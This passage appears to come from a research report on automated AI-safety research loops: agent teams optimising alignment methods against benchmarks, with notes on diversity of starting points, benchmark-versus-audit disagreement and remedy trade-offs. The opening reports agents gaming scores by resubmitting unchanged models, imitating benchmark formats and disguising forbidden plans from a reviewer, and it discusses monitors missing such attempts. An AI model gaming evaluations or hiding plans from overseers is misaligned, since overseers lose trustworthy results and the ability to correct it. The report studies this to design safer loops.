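- In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format.
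- In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

None of these attempts became a winning method. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

The 2.4% includes failed attempts but not those the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Wen and colleagues give no comparable rate, so the two studies can't show how much the added protections reduced cheating.

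Two-thirds of the attempts depended on noise in the score. A loop can remove the reward for these, without giving agents less feedback, by averaging repeated scores for the same model. Resubmitting then brings no expected gain and makes the score more accurate. Keeping the better of two scores instead would make the result too high by 0.56 standard errors on average.

### Why starting directions seemed to matter only once

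Chen and colleagues tested starting points much more thoroughly than Wen and colleagues had. They started each of 30 runs from one human proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups of runs covered the same failures and models and ended with about the same results.

Every agent in a guided team got the same proposal, so that comparison tests the effect of human guidance but not of variety. A smaller experiment on jailbreaks tested variety directly. It compared teams with no human proposal, teams whose five agents shared one, and teams whose agents each had a different one, with seven runs of each type. All three types scored about the same, with the unguided teams slightly ahead.

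The different proposals made the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits (equivalent to 3.7 equally used methods), compared with 1.5 bits (2.8 methods) for a shared proposal. The difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and in the second half of the runs all three types of run were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 methods.

| | Weak-to-strong study | August study (jailbreaks) |
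|---|---|---|
| Starting points | A vague direction for each agent | A detailed human proposal for each agent |
| Agents per team | 9 | 5 |
| Teams per setting | 1 | 7 |
| Variety later in the run | Remained | Disappeared |
| Effect on the score | Large gain | No clear gain |

The August study is stronger evidence because it repeated each setting, and it makes it doubtful that varied starting points help in general. It couldn't test whether lasting variety helps, since none of its teams stayed varied. The task may also matter. Jailbreaks already had well-known remedies, and all the teams began with a survey of published methods, so even an unguided team had good ideas to start from. Weak-to-strong supervision has fewer established solutions, which leaves more room for an unusual direction to succeed.

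The agents' instructions may also explain why the variety disappeared. The agents had to implement the human proposal first but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. They could also see one another's results and code, which made it easy to switch to the leading method.

### When the score can't recognise a better idea

The strongest convergence in the August study was in the methods proposed for sycophancy, 98% of which relied on the same technique from the literature, training a model on those of its own answers that don't give in to the user. When Chen and colleagues restricted agents to ordinary training on example answers, the best methods closed only 4.5% to 6.0% of the gap. Allowing one form of the popular technique raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from one run, but the technique seems to have worked, at least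 according to the benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues then did two more runs to force the agents to try less obvious ideas. In these runs, the agents could train with a method only after an AI judge rated it surprising enough. The table compares the winning methods with those from ordinary runs.

| Failure | Gap closed, ordinary run | Gap closed, surprising ideas only | Petri audit of the surprising method |
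|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 23% | 34% | Worse than the ordinary winner |
| Power seeking | 41% | 41% | Much safer than the ordinary winner |

For sycophancy, a new method scored better on the benchmarks but worse in the audit, where it was barely safer than the untrained model. For power seeking, two methods scored equally on the benchmarks, but one was much safer in the audit. A loop that relied on the benchmarks would have chosen the worse method in the first case and could not have identified the better one in the second. There was only one run for each failure, so these results don't show how often the benchmarks and the audit disagree. The audit also uses an AI judge, which makes errors.

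The benchmark scores separated bad methods from decent ones better than they separated decent ones from the best. For prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard and scored them from 1 to 10. A method near the middle improved on the untrained model by 6.2 points, and the winner by 6.6. For deception, the winner did no better than a method near the middle. They audited only four methods for each failure, so they could have missed small gains near the top.

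This may be why broader exploration wasn't associated with higher scores across the ten failures. On average, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. If the benchmarks can't distinguish between the methods tried after that, teams won't be able to select the better ideas that a more varied search produces.

### Trade-offs between the remedies

Detailed feedback helps agents improve their methods, but it also gives them more information to exploit. The weak-to-strong study shows that limiting the number of scores agents receive is a poor compromise, because only a very strict limit stops hacks. Changing what agents submit and how the loop treats repeated scores looks more promising. In the August study, agents could still make about 150 attempts and see their results on each benchmark, but they could not test single answers.

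Sharing results saves agents from repeating failed experiments, but it also draws them all towards the current leading approach. When Chen and colleagues prevented agents working on sycophancy from seeing one another's findings, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. That fall is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it is weak evidence of how much sharing helps. A team could let agents work separately for the first 20 or so attempts and share results afterwards, though neither study tried this.

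Stricter checks make each attempt take longer. The August study's check would need about four times as many prompts, 800 instead of 200, to catch drops in instruction-following half as large. Running all 800 for every method would slow the search, but running them only for the finalists would add little time. The same is true of independent audits, as long as the agents don't see the results.
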